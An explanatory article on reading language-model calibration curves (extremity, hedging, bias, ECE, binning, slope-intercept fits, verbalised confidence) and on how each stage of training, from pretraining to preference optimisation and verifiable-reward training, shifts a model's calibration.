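# What the shape of a language model's calibration curve reveals about its training

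## What a calibration curve shows, and how language models are trained

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on 70 of the 100 days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the match is as good at every other probability. The idea also applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they produce probabilities too. A language model gives a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one) and chooses among the candidates. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition: among the predictions a model makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct.

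A researcher can get such a probability by reading it off the model's output probabilities, asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, or asking the model to write down a number. Stated probability is the general term for all of these, and they may differ for a single question.

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots observed frequency (vertical) against stated probability (horizontal). Suppose a model answers 500 yes-or-no questions, giving "yes" a probability of 10 per cent for a hundred of them, 30 per cent for another hundred, and so on up to 90 per cent.

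| Stated probability of "yes" | Questions | Answer was "yes" | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |

Each row gives one point. If the model were perfectly calibrated, all five points would lie on the diagonal. Instead they lie on a flatter line, above the diagonal on the left (where the model gave a probability of 10 per cent and the answer was "yes" a quarter of the time) and below it on the right. A real model's probabilities are seldom limited to five round numbers, so an analyst usually sorts them into bins and plots one point per bin. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) calls this procedure "binning and counting".

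### Three ways to miss the diagonal

The model in the table shows extremity, which means its stated probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. A person makes the same error when they say they are certain of things but are right only three times in four. Hedging is the opposite error, where the stated probabilities are too close to the middle. Asymmetric bias favours one side whatever the question. For example, a model that leans toward "yes" overestimates the probability of "yes" both when it is likely and when it is unlikely.

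The next table sets the three side by side, again with a hundred questions at each stated probability. The entries are observed frequencies.

| Stated probability of "yes" | Extremity | Hedging | Bias toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% | 6% |
| 30% | 40% | 14% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 70% | 60% | 86% | 56% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% | 83% |

The patterns are easier to compare in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). It is 0 at 50 per cent, 2.2 at 90 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent, and it is −2.2 at 10 per cent and −4.6 at 1 per cent. This scale stretches the two ends, where a small change in probability matters most. Going from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.4, while going from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.7, because this halves the chance of being wrong.

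The three columns become nearly straight lines when plotted in log-odds. The observed log-odds are half the stated ones under extremity (a stated 90 per cent is 2.2, and an observed 75 per cent is 1.1), a little more than twice the stated ones under hedging, and about 0.6 lower throughout under the bias toward "yes". The slope and intercept of each line therefore describe most of the miscalibration. Actual curves can be less regular, and a bias may well be stronger on one side of the middle than on the other.

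### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without having any information about the individual case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a mailbox in which 80 per cent of the messages are spam. A filter that assigns every message an 80 per cent probability of being spam is calibrated. If it then classifies everything above 50 per cent as spam, it is also right 80 per cent of the time, but it never identifies a legitimate message. Another filter might assign 95 per cent to obvious spam and 30 per cent to a likely letter from a friend, reach the same accuracy, and be far more useful.

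The constant filter lacks resolution, which is the degree to which stated probabilities separate the cases that turn out one way from those that turn out the other. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert treat resolution and calibration (which their field calls reliability) as independent properties. They conclude that a statistician with a record of past outcomes can always correct the calibration by relabelling the probabilities, but that this doesn't improve resolution. In the first table, for example, the statistician could read "90 per cent" as "75 per cent".

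### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, written as 1 or 0. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

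Roitman works through a case in which the true probability is 70 per cent. A forecaster who states 70 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.210, and one who states either 90 or 50 per cent has 0.250. The expected log loss is 0.611 for a forecast of 70 per cent, 0.764 for 90 per cent and 0.693 for 50 per cent. The truthful forecast therefore has the lowest expected loss under both rules. The Brier score penalises the other two forecasts equally, but log loss penalises 90 per cent more than 50 per cent, and it grows without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty about something false.

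Expected log loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. If the true probability is a and the stated one is q, the expected loss is −a·log q − (1−a)·log(1−q). Its derivative with respect to q is (1−a)/(1−q) − a/q, which is zero only when q = a. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the second derivative to confirm that this point is the minimum. Dimitriadis and colleagues class misclassification error, the complement of accuracy, as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one half the stated probability falls. If the true probability is 70 per cent, stating 51 per cent and stating 99 per cent give the same expected error.

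The Brier score also reflects the trade-off between calibration and resolution. It equals a term for miscalibration, minus a term for resolution, plus a term for how unpredictable the events are. For the overconfident model in the first table, this comes to 0.013 − 0.029 + 0.250 = 0.234. A model that assigned 50 per cent to all 500 questions would have no calibration error but a worse score, 0.250. Relabelling the overconfident model's probabilities would lower its score to 0.221.

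Researchers on language models more often report expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into bins, take the gap between average stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

The gaps in the first table are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 15 points, so the ECE is 10 points. The hedging column has gaps of 9, 16, 0, 16 and 9, and the model biased toward "yes" has gaps of 4, 11, 14, 14 and 7. Both also have an ECE of 10 points. The three models get the same ECE even though each has a different fault and needs a different correction. The constant spam filter gets an ECE of zero, which Mucsányi and colleagues describe as a way to game the measure.

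*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) warns for this reason that a nonzero ECE can be a mixture of over- and underconfidence. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) partly address this by splitting the error into an overconfident part, where the outcome the model favours is less likely than stated, and an underconfident part, where it is more likely. In the table above, the split separates extremity, which is all overconfidence, from hedging, which is all underconfidence. It works less well for the bias toward "yes". That model favours "no" too weakly at 10 and 30 per cent and "yes" too strongly at 70 and 90 per cent, so its single bias looks like two problems unless the whole curve is examined.

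### Older readers of curves

Weather forecasters read calibration curves this way decades before anyone drew one for a language model. The US National Weather Service began adding rain probabilities to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

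*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) uses the shape of calibration curves to infer causes. The outlooks gave the chance that a coming month or season would be unusually warm, cool, wet or dry. The curves were shifted, with warm outcomes 10 to 14 percentage points more frequent than the forecasts implied. Wilks linked this shift to the climate, which was warmer and wetter in 1995–98 than the 1961–90 averages the forecasters were using. Wilks also fitted slopes to the probabilities themselves, rather than to their log-odds. Slopes of 0.62 and 0.44 for dry and wet months indicated overconfidence, while a slope of 1.85 for warm seasons forecast half a month ahead indicated underconfidence.

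Medical statisticians use similar terms for models that predict a patient's risk. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) link risks that are too extreme to overfitting, in which a model too complex for its data learns the noise along with the pattern. They link risks that are uniformly too high to moving the model to a place where the disease is rarer. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* interprets the calibration slopes of four COVID-19 models, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, as signs of overfitting.

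But the textbook reading can fail. Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart-disease model developed on patients of whom 31 per cent had the disease. When doctors in Innsbruck tested it on patients of whom 44 per cent had the disease, the predicted risks were too extreme and too high. The higher rate alone would have made the predicted risks too low, so something else about the patients or the measurements must have outweighed it.

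Predicting a curve's shape from a known fault is safer than inferring the fault from the shape. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) starts with one forecast for Italy and deliberately distorts it. Dividing the forecast by four lifted most of the curve well above the diagonal, pushing its values outward gave an inverse S, and pulling them inward gave an S. But an inverse S can have other causes. Meteorologists often run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and use the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. According to *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025), a small number of runs tilts the curve toward the shape of overconfidence. With only ten runs, chance alone scatters the share toward the extremes. The same applies when a language model's probability comes from counting a handful of repeated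 answers.

### What each stage of training rewards

To read a language model's curve as Wilks read the weather outlooks, one has to know how the model was trained. Training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers, to raise a measured quantity that differs from stage to stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows one model family, Tülu 3, through all the stages, starting with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and continuing with a copy of the model saved after each later stage.

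Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token at each point in an existing document, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is log loss with the sign reversed, extended from two outcomes to a whole vocabulary. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained to answer requests.

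Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same log loss as pretraining but on different text. The model trains on example requests paired with responses, about 940,000 pairs for Tülu 3. The loss is lower when the model gives higher probability to the tokens of the example response.

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between two responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both methods reward responses for being preferred. The comparisons can be based on something other than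 human taste, and the two responses can differ greatly in quality. In the DPO experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for trivia and school mathematics, an empty string.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes an answer, often after long written reasoning, and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) uses as a comparison an RLVR set-up with no explicit reward for calibration.

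These rewards push stated probabilities in different directions. Suppose the answer to 70 per cent of a group of questions is "yes", and a model cannot tell the questions apart. Under log loss, its best policy is to put 70 per cent on "yes". If it instead receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers "yes" with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1−q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q = 1, so the same model's best policy is now to answer "yes" every time. Real training stops short of either optimum, so the calculation predicts the direction of the effect but is little guide to its size.

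The hypothesis is that each reward distorts the curve in its own way, so a curve's shape carries information about the training. Two papers give it some support. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) divides training methods by whether their loss is proper, and finds a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B worse calibrated than its base and instruction-tuned relatives. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares three ways of training reasoning models and concludes that the models' patterns of confidence are closely tied to the training objective. Both papers start with known training and measure the resulting calibration, as the earthquake experiment did. Diagnosis has to infer the training from the curve, and overly extreme probabilities could result from a reward for correct answers, from overfitting, or from a researcher drawing too few samples.

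Anyone who wants to use a calibration curve to infer how a model was trained will usually have to plot the curve themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

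## Drawing the curve and measuring its shape

An analyst must first choose which of the model's stated probabilities to plot, because the choice can determine whether the curve falls above or below the diagonal.

### Four probabilities for one answer

Token confidence comes from the model's output probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model gives to the letter it chose. For a free-text answer of several tokens, multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the exact string. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that token confidence is the only kind of confidence that exists by construction, whereas an analyst has to elicit or interpret the others.

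The probability a model gives a string can be lower than the probability it gives the answer, because the model divides the answer's probability among different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president." *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by showing the model lettered options before it chose.

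Sampled confidence avoids this problem by counting responses with the same meaning together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* drew 50 responses to each question, reduced each to a short answer with a text-matching rule or a second model, and used the share of the most common answer as the stated probability. The curve then shows how often the most common answer is right, which can differ a good deal from how often a single response is right. When base models reasoned in writing about school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always correct but often had only a weak plurality, so the curve lay above the diagonal.

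In P(True), the model proposes an answer, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the probability of "True" becomes the stated probability. Kadavath and colleagues found it well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples and less so without them. The examples mainly improved calibration rather than resolution. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) illustrates how much such measures can differ. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B had an ECE of 0.32 or 0.34 with a true-or-false check, depending on the prompt. The ECE was 0.38 with the average likelihood of the answer's tokens and 0.58 with their summed likelihood.

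Verbalised confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared it with token confidence on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In African languages the ECE was 0.561 for verbalised confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, while in English the two were about equal. The extra error remained on questions where both prompts led to the same answer, so it didn't come from the prompts producing different answers.

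There are fewer ways to measure confidence in models that write long reasoning before they answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, say that repeated sampling takes too much compute when each response runs to thousands of tokens. They also see no feasible way to combine the probabilities of all those tokens into one coherent confidence score. Verbalised confidence is therefore the easy choice, although they warn that reasoning step by step may itself make a model overconfident in its conclusion.

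### The text before the answer

Even for a single kind of confidence, the prompt can determine the diagnosis. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers fixed and changed only the text before them. They gave five open instruction-tuned models questions from four datasets, for 20 model-dataset combinations, and asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They then measured the token confidence of each guess both after the prompt that had produced it and after the question alone.

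Token confidence averaged 73 per cent after the original prompt and 15 per cent after the bare question. The first average was above the model's accuracy in all 20 combinations, and the second was below it in 18. An analyst would conclude from the first measurement that the models were overconfident and from the second that they were underconfident, even though the answers and grades were the same.

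Relabelling the probabilities wouldn't reconcile the two, because the prompt also changed their order. The chance that a right answer had higher token confidence than a wrong one was 57 per cent after the bare question and 76 per cent after the original prompt. Most of the change came with the instruction to give only a short answer, and the request for a probability barely improved the ranking. Without the short-answer instruction, a chat model is presumably likely to begin with a full sentence, which makes a two-word reply improbable whether or not it is right.

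Kim and Kang measured the gap in ECE between verbalised and token confidence. They found that changing the context moved this gap by an average of 0.287 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.140 in their base versions. The base result is less certain because three of the five base models failed to follow the requested format so often that more than 60 per cent of their answers were unusable. When a base model and its trained descendant are compared using one prompt, the difference between their curves may therefore partly reflect how each model responds to that prompt.

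The grading rule also moves the curve up or down, even when the model stays the same. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting an answer that contained it, average accuracy fell from 49 to 39 per cent across 15 combinations. They ask researchers to report the full prompt, how they combined token probabilities and the grading rule, because a correction fitted in one context did not work in another.

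### Top-answer and all-options curves

A top-answer curve plots only the probability of the answer the model chose. An all-options curve plots the probability of every option, or follows one fixed event such as "the answer is yes". *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) describes top-answer calibration as the most common notion, because an analyst only has to consider the highest probability. In one paper, Kadavath and colleagues included every option in their calibration charts but only the most likely one in their ECE, so the ECE isn't the average distance between the charted line and the diagonal.

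This choice can hide a fault. Take the model biased toward "yes" in the previous section. When it gives "yes" 70 per cent, "yes" is right 56 per cent of the time. When it gives "yes" 30 per cent, its top answer is "no" at 70 per cent, and "no" is right 81 per cent of the time. If the two cases are equally common, a top-answer curve averages them and puts the point at 68.5 per cent, almost on the diagonal. At 90 per cent confidence, the point is at 88.5 per cent. Pooling both options of every question hides the bias in the same way, because "yes" at 70 per cent and "no" at 70 per cent go into one bin. The analyst has to plot "yes" separately to see the bias.

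A top-answer curve falls below the diagonal if the model is biased toward its own answer, whichever option that is, or if its probabilities are too extreme. Suppose the four options of a question have true probabilities of 55, 25, 15 and 5 per cent. A model that is too extreme might exaggerate all the differences by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100. A model that is biased toward its own answer might only multiply the odds of the leading option by 2.8.

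| Option | True probability | Stated, extremity | Stated, bias toward own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 55% | 78% | 78% |
| B | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| C | 15% | 6% | 7% |
| D | 5% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Both models produce the same point on a top-answer curve, 78 per cent stated and 55 per cent observed, but they differ on the rejected options. Under the bias toward the model's own answer, each rejected option is about twice as likely as stated. Under extremity, the error grows as the option gets less likely, from a factor of 1.6 for B to almost 8 for D. This difference appears at the left end of an all-options curve, provided there are enough cases to measure frequencies of a few per cent.

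### Bins and margins of error

Each point on a curve is an estimate from a limited number of cases. If a bin holds n cases with an observed frequency of p, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). At 75 per cent accuracy, a bin of 50 has a margin of ±12 points and a bin of 1,000 has ±3. In the previous section's example of extremity, the bins of 100 have margins of 8 to 10 points at the four stated probabilities where the model errs. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the 15-point gaps, but the 10-point gaps are borderline.

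ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers in ten equal bins would still have an ECE of 4 or 5 points. Checking many bins also produces false alarms. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, points out that with a hundred bins, about five will fall outside their 95 per cent margins by chance.

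Larger bins have smaller margins of error, but opposite errors within them can cancel out. Suppose a bin from 60 to 80 per cent contains 100 answers with a stated probability of 62 per cent, of which 72 are right, and 100 at 78 per cent, of which 68 are right. The average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 70 per cent, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal, even though the model is 10 points underconfident on half the answers and 10 points overconfident on the rest.

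The choice of bin edges also affects the curve. With bins of equal width, some points are based on only a few cases, because most models state high probabilities far more often than low ones. Bins with equal numbers of cases give the points similar margins of error, but cluster them where the model's stated probabilities are most common. Xenopoulos and colleagues plot one model both ways. It seems well calibrated with equal-count bins, but miscalibrated between 50 and 90 per cent with equal-width bins. They trace the habit of using ten bins to a table of rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. A sensible precaution is to draw the curve with several different numbers of bins and print the number of cases beside each point.

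### Smoothing and running totals

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a moving average. The height of the curve at 70 per cent is the average outcome across all cases, with most weight on those whose stated probability is near 70 per cent. One reason for smoothing is that exact ECE can jump when the probabilities barely move. A model that states 50 per cent for every question has an ECE of zero if half the answers are "yes". If it states 50.1 per cent when the answer is "yes" and 49.9 per cent when it is "no", its exact ECE is almost 0.5.

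The width of the weighting, or bandwidth, determines how much detail the curve shows. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the bandwidth at which the smoothed error equals the bandwidth itself. Widening the bandwidth never increases the error, so a program can find this point by repeatedly halving the search range. In their plots, the line is thicker where predictions are denser, and a shaded band shows the uncertainty, which they estimate by bootstrapping (resampling the cases with replacement and recalculating the curve many times). In their example, the binned ECE is 0.161 and the smoothed error is 0.138 ± 0.016.

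The bandwidth rule gives the worst-calibrated models the blurriest curves, because the bandwidth equals the smoothed error. A smoothed error of 0.14, for example, means a bandwidth of 14 percentage points, which blurs any narrower feature. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) also criticises the plots for leaving out sharpness, a property related to resolution, which makes it harder to choose between two correction methods. The name "Smooth ECE" is ambiguous too, since *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different metric under that name, with a fixed width of 0.01.

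Tygert's method plots a running total, which requires no bins or bandwidth. The analyst sorts the cases by stated probability, then adds up the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated probability for each case in turn. The line is level where the model is calibrated, rises where events are more frequent than stated, and falls where they are less frequent. In the previous section's example of extremity, the line climbs to 25 by the middle of the 500 questions and returns to zero, forming a hill. Hedging produces a valley of the same size, and the bias toward "yes" produces a steady descent to −50.

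Chance alone would move the total by about 9 over those 500 questions, and Tygert marks the size of this movement on each plot. The total can drift in one direction for a while by chance, so only long, steep stretches are good evidence of miscalibration. In a simulation with 100 cases, Tygert found the binned curves hard to interpret, but the running total showed roughly the right error at both ends of the scale.

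The choice among these methods matters little for a single summary number. Kim and Kang tried three alternatives to ten-bin ECE, and none changed their comparison by more than 0.027 on average, about a tenth of the prompt's effect. The choice matters more for interpreting the curve's shape, because some methods may hide opposite errors and narrow features that others show.

### Fitting a slope and an intercept

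ECE depends on where a model's predictions lie as well as on how distorted they are. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) argue in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* that this makes it a poor way to rank models. Suppose two models both state log-odds twice as large as they should be. One states 60 per cent for everything and is right 55 per cent of the time, while the other states 90 per cent and is right 75 per cent of the time. Their ECEs are 5 and 15 points, even though the distortion is the same.

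A fitted line describes the distortion itself:

log-odds of observed frequency = a + b × log-odds of stated probability

Logistic regression estimates the intercept a and the slope b from individual cases, without bins. It finds the values that give the corrected probabilities the lowest log loss. Using this line to correct a model's probabilities is called Platt scaling, or temperature scaling if a is fixed at zero.

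The statistician David Cox proposed the method in 1958 (*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*). He was checking whether a set of probabilities agreed with yes-or-no outcomes, and he published the method in a four-page note, "Two further applications of a model for binary regression" (listed in Battey 2022, *D. R. Cox*). He didn't use the word "calibration" in the note and called the slope a measure of "spread". The term fits, since a slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too spread out.

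| Fault | Fit | Stated | Log-odds, stated → observed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity | a = 0, b = 0.5 | 90% | 2.20 → 1.10 | 75% |
| | | 10% | −2.20 → −1.10 | 25% |
| Hedging | a = 0, b = 1.73 | 70% | 0.85 → 1.47 | 81% |
| | | 30% | −0.85 → −1.47 | 19% |
| Bias toward "yes" | a = −0.8, b = 1 | 80% | 1.39 → 0.59 | 64% |
| | | 50% | 0 → −0.80 | 31% |
| | | 20% | −1.39 → −2.19 | 10% |

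In terms of odds, a slope of 0.5 takes the square root, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. An intercept of −0.8 multiplies all the odds by 0.45, so the bias affects the middle of the scale as well as the ends.

Because the fit uses every case, it can be fairly precise even when single bins are not. The previous section's 500 questions with extremity give a slope of about 0.5, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.63. Smaller samples give wider intervals. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tested a model on 160 women, 23 of whom had the condition. It found a slope of 0.56, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.09, which includes 1, the slope for perfect spread.

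That study misreads its fitted intercept of −1.83 as a sign that the predicted risks were too low. In the formula above, a negative intercept means they were too high, and a stated risk of 50 per cent would correspond to an observed 14 per cent. The reported ECE of 0.341 is also hard to reconcile with risks that were too low, since only about 14 per cent of the women had the condition.

The intercept also affects how the slope should be read. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* gives the usual interpretation of a slope below 1, that low predicted risks are too low and high ones too high, but only for a model whose average prediction is about right. The fitted line crosses the diagonal where the log-odds equal a/(1−b). In the diabetes example, this is at a predicted risk of 1.5 per cent, so nearly every prediction is too high, although the slope alone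 would suggest that the low ones are too low.

A pure shift is easier to recognise than to explain. According to the documentation of calzone, a software package for measuring calibration, an intercept away from 0 with a slope near 1 probably means the event has become more or less common. *Evaluation of a five-year predicted survival model for cystic fibrosis* reports that pattern, with slopes near 1 and intercepts of 0.33, 0.62 and 0.74 in three groups of patients. With a slope of exactly 1, an intercept of 0.74 means that patients given a 10 per cent risk of death actually have a 19 per cent risk. But the researchers attributed the shift to the exclusion of transplanted patients, which had made predicted survival too optimistic.

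Multiple-choice questions need a different reference point. With four options, a model that has no information about the answer assigns 25 per cent to each, so extremity pushes probabilities away from 25 rather than 50 per cent. A line with a slope of 0.5 through the 25 per cent point has an intercept of −0.55. An analyst who pooled all four options and expected an intercept of zero would mistake the extremity for bias.

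### What two numbers leave out

A straight line can have the ideal intercept and slope, a = 0 and b = 1, and still fit the curve badly. calzone's *COX calibration analysis* warns that this can happen when a model is overconfident at low and high probabilities and underconfident in between. The analyst should therefore always plot the fitted line over the curve.

Another common failure is a curve with different slopes above and below 50 per cent. For example, a model may be calibrated when it favours "no" but overconfident when it favours "yes". Its stated 10, 30 and 50 per cent are accurate, but its 70 per cent should be 60 and its 90 per cent should be 75. With equal numbers at each value, a single fit gives a slope of about 0.72 and an intercept of about −0.25. That line wrongly adjusts the accurate 10 per cent to 14, and adjusts the 90 per cent only to 79 instead of 75. Fitting each side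 separately gives the correct slopes of 0.5 above 50 per cent and 1 below it. A top-answer curve would hide this difference because it combines the two sides before the fit.

One problem with verbalised confidence is that models keep repeating a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 across three datasets. Each model used between 15 and 28 distinct values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 per cent of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68 per cent of the questions and was right on 79 per cent of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42 per cent of the questions and was right on 85 per cent of those.

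Such a curve has only two or three well-measured points, often all above 90 per cent. Many combinations of slope and intercept pass close to them, so the fit can't reliably distinguish extremity from a general upward bias. A stated 100 per cent is worse, because its log-odds are infinite. The analyst has to replace it with a smaller number, and the measured extremity depends on that arbitrary choice. For a line through the middle of the scale and Gemini's 79 per cent, replacing 100 with 99 per cent gives a slope of 0.29, while replacing it with 99.9 gives 0.19.

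Dai and Wang found that the clumps were hard to remove. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models kept answering near the top instead of spreading over the new range. The models also still preferred round numbers on scales with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73. A scale from 0 to 20 helped somewhat. For every model, it improved a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. The measure rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.71 to 0.79 for the smaller Llama-3-8B.

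An analyst with access to output probabilities can calculate a more precise confidence value than the number the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a scale where the model writes one digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a tenth of the range. Averaging the midpoints of those tenths, weighted by the probability of each digit, gives a continuous value. If the model puts 60 per cent on the digit 9 and 40 per cent on 7, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 87 per cent, whereas the written answer would have been just 9. This method spreads out clumped confidence values, but it cannot produce one below 5 or above 95 per cent.

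The table below lists the fitted values and some candidate causes for each shape. The values are for yes-or-no questions unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Shape | Fitted values | Candidate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter than the diagonal, crossing it near the middle (extremity) | b below 1, a near 0 | Reward for preferred or correct answers; overfitting; sampled confidence from too few responses |
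| Steeper than the diagonal, crossing it near the middle (hedging) | b above 1, a near 0 | Correct reasoning that ends in scattered answers; averaging of several probabilities; a correction for overconfidence that went too far |
| Whole curve below the diagonal | a below 0, b near 1 | Lean toward "yes"; "yes" rarer in the test than in training; stricter grading |
| Whole curve above the diagonal | a above 0, b near 1 | Lean toward "no"; "yes" commoner in the test than in training; probability divided among phrasings of one answer |
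| Bend at the middle | Different b on each side | Lean that appears only when the model favours one answer; different kinds of question on each side |
| Top-answer curve below the diagonal | a and b hard to separate | Extremity or bias toward the model's own answer, until an all-options curve separates them |
| A few clumps at round numbers | Unstable, especially with 0 or 100% | Habitual numbers in verbalised confidence; a coarse answer scale |

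## Pretraining: why the curve starts near the diagonal

A base model's curve usually lies close to the diagonal, even though pretraining never measures calibration. Pretraining minimizes log loss, so a model whose probabilities are systematically wrong could lower its loss with a simple adjustment, and long training tends to make such adjustments.

### Easy gains

Suppose a model assigns its favoured answer a probability of 70 per cent on a group of questions and is right on 60 per cent of them. Counting only whether the favoured answer is right, its average log loss is −0.6·log 0.7 − 0.4·log 0.3, or 0.696. Assigning it 60 per cent instead would lower the loss to 0.673, about 3 per cent less. The model could do this by multiplying the favoured answer's probability by some factor s and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, without learning anything new about the questions.

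This adjustment changes the loss by log(0.7s + 0.3) − 0.6·log s. At s = 1, where the model starts, the derivative is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Training that lowers the loss therefore reduces s until the gap closes, at about s = 0.64. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same derivative to whole texts. It groups all texts whose probability exceeds a threshold and shows that the size of the derivative equals the difference between the total probability the model gives that group and the share of real text in it. Matching these two quantities is a weak form of calibration, because it involves only one threshold, and a model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass.

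Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, a model that attained the true probabilities would be calibrated, but no language model attains them, and an imperfect model could in principle be badly calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the perfect optimum with a weaker condition, local loss optimality. A model meets it if no adjustment to its outputs from a chosen family would reduce the loss by much. They prove that a model that meets the condition for a family of gradual adjustments is close to calibrated, and that a nearly calibrated model nearly meets the condition. They say only that well-trained networks plausibly meet it.

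Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested whether recalibration could reduce the log loss of 45 public base models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a slope and an intercept, as in the previous section, to the probability of each model's most probable next token. They fitted the correction on half of a set of 96 recent web texts, scored it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. It reduced the log loss by at most 0.044 per cent, and slightly increased it for one model. More flexible corrections, which could adjust the whole vocabulary, reduced it by less than 0.34 per cent. These reductions are a lower bound on the calibration error, since a better correction might reduce the loss further. The ECE for next tokens was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points in the 23 Pythia and Qwen models for which they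 report it.

Many image classifiers also train on log loss and end up severely overconfident, so log loss alone doesn't explain why base language models are well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Language model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise, while image classifier developers care about accuracy and often continue as the held-out loss gets worse. On this account, a base model that gives extreme probabilities on ordinary text is more likely to have overfitted than to have been trained with the wrong kind of loss.

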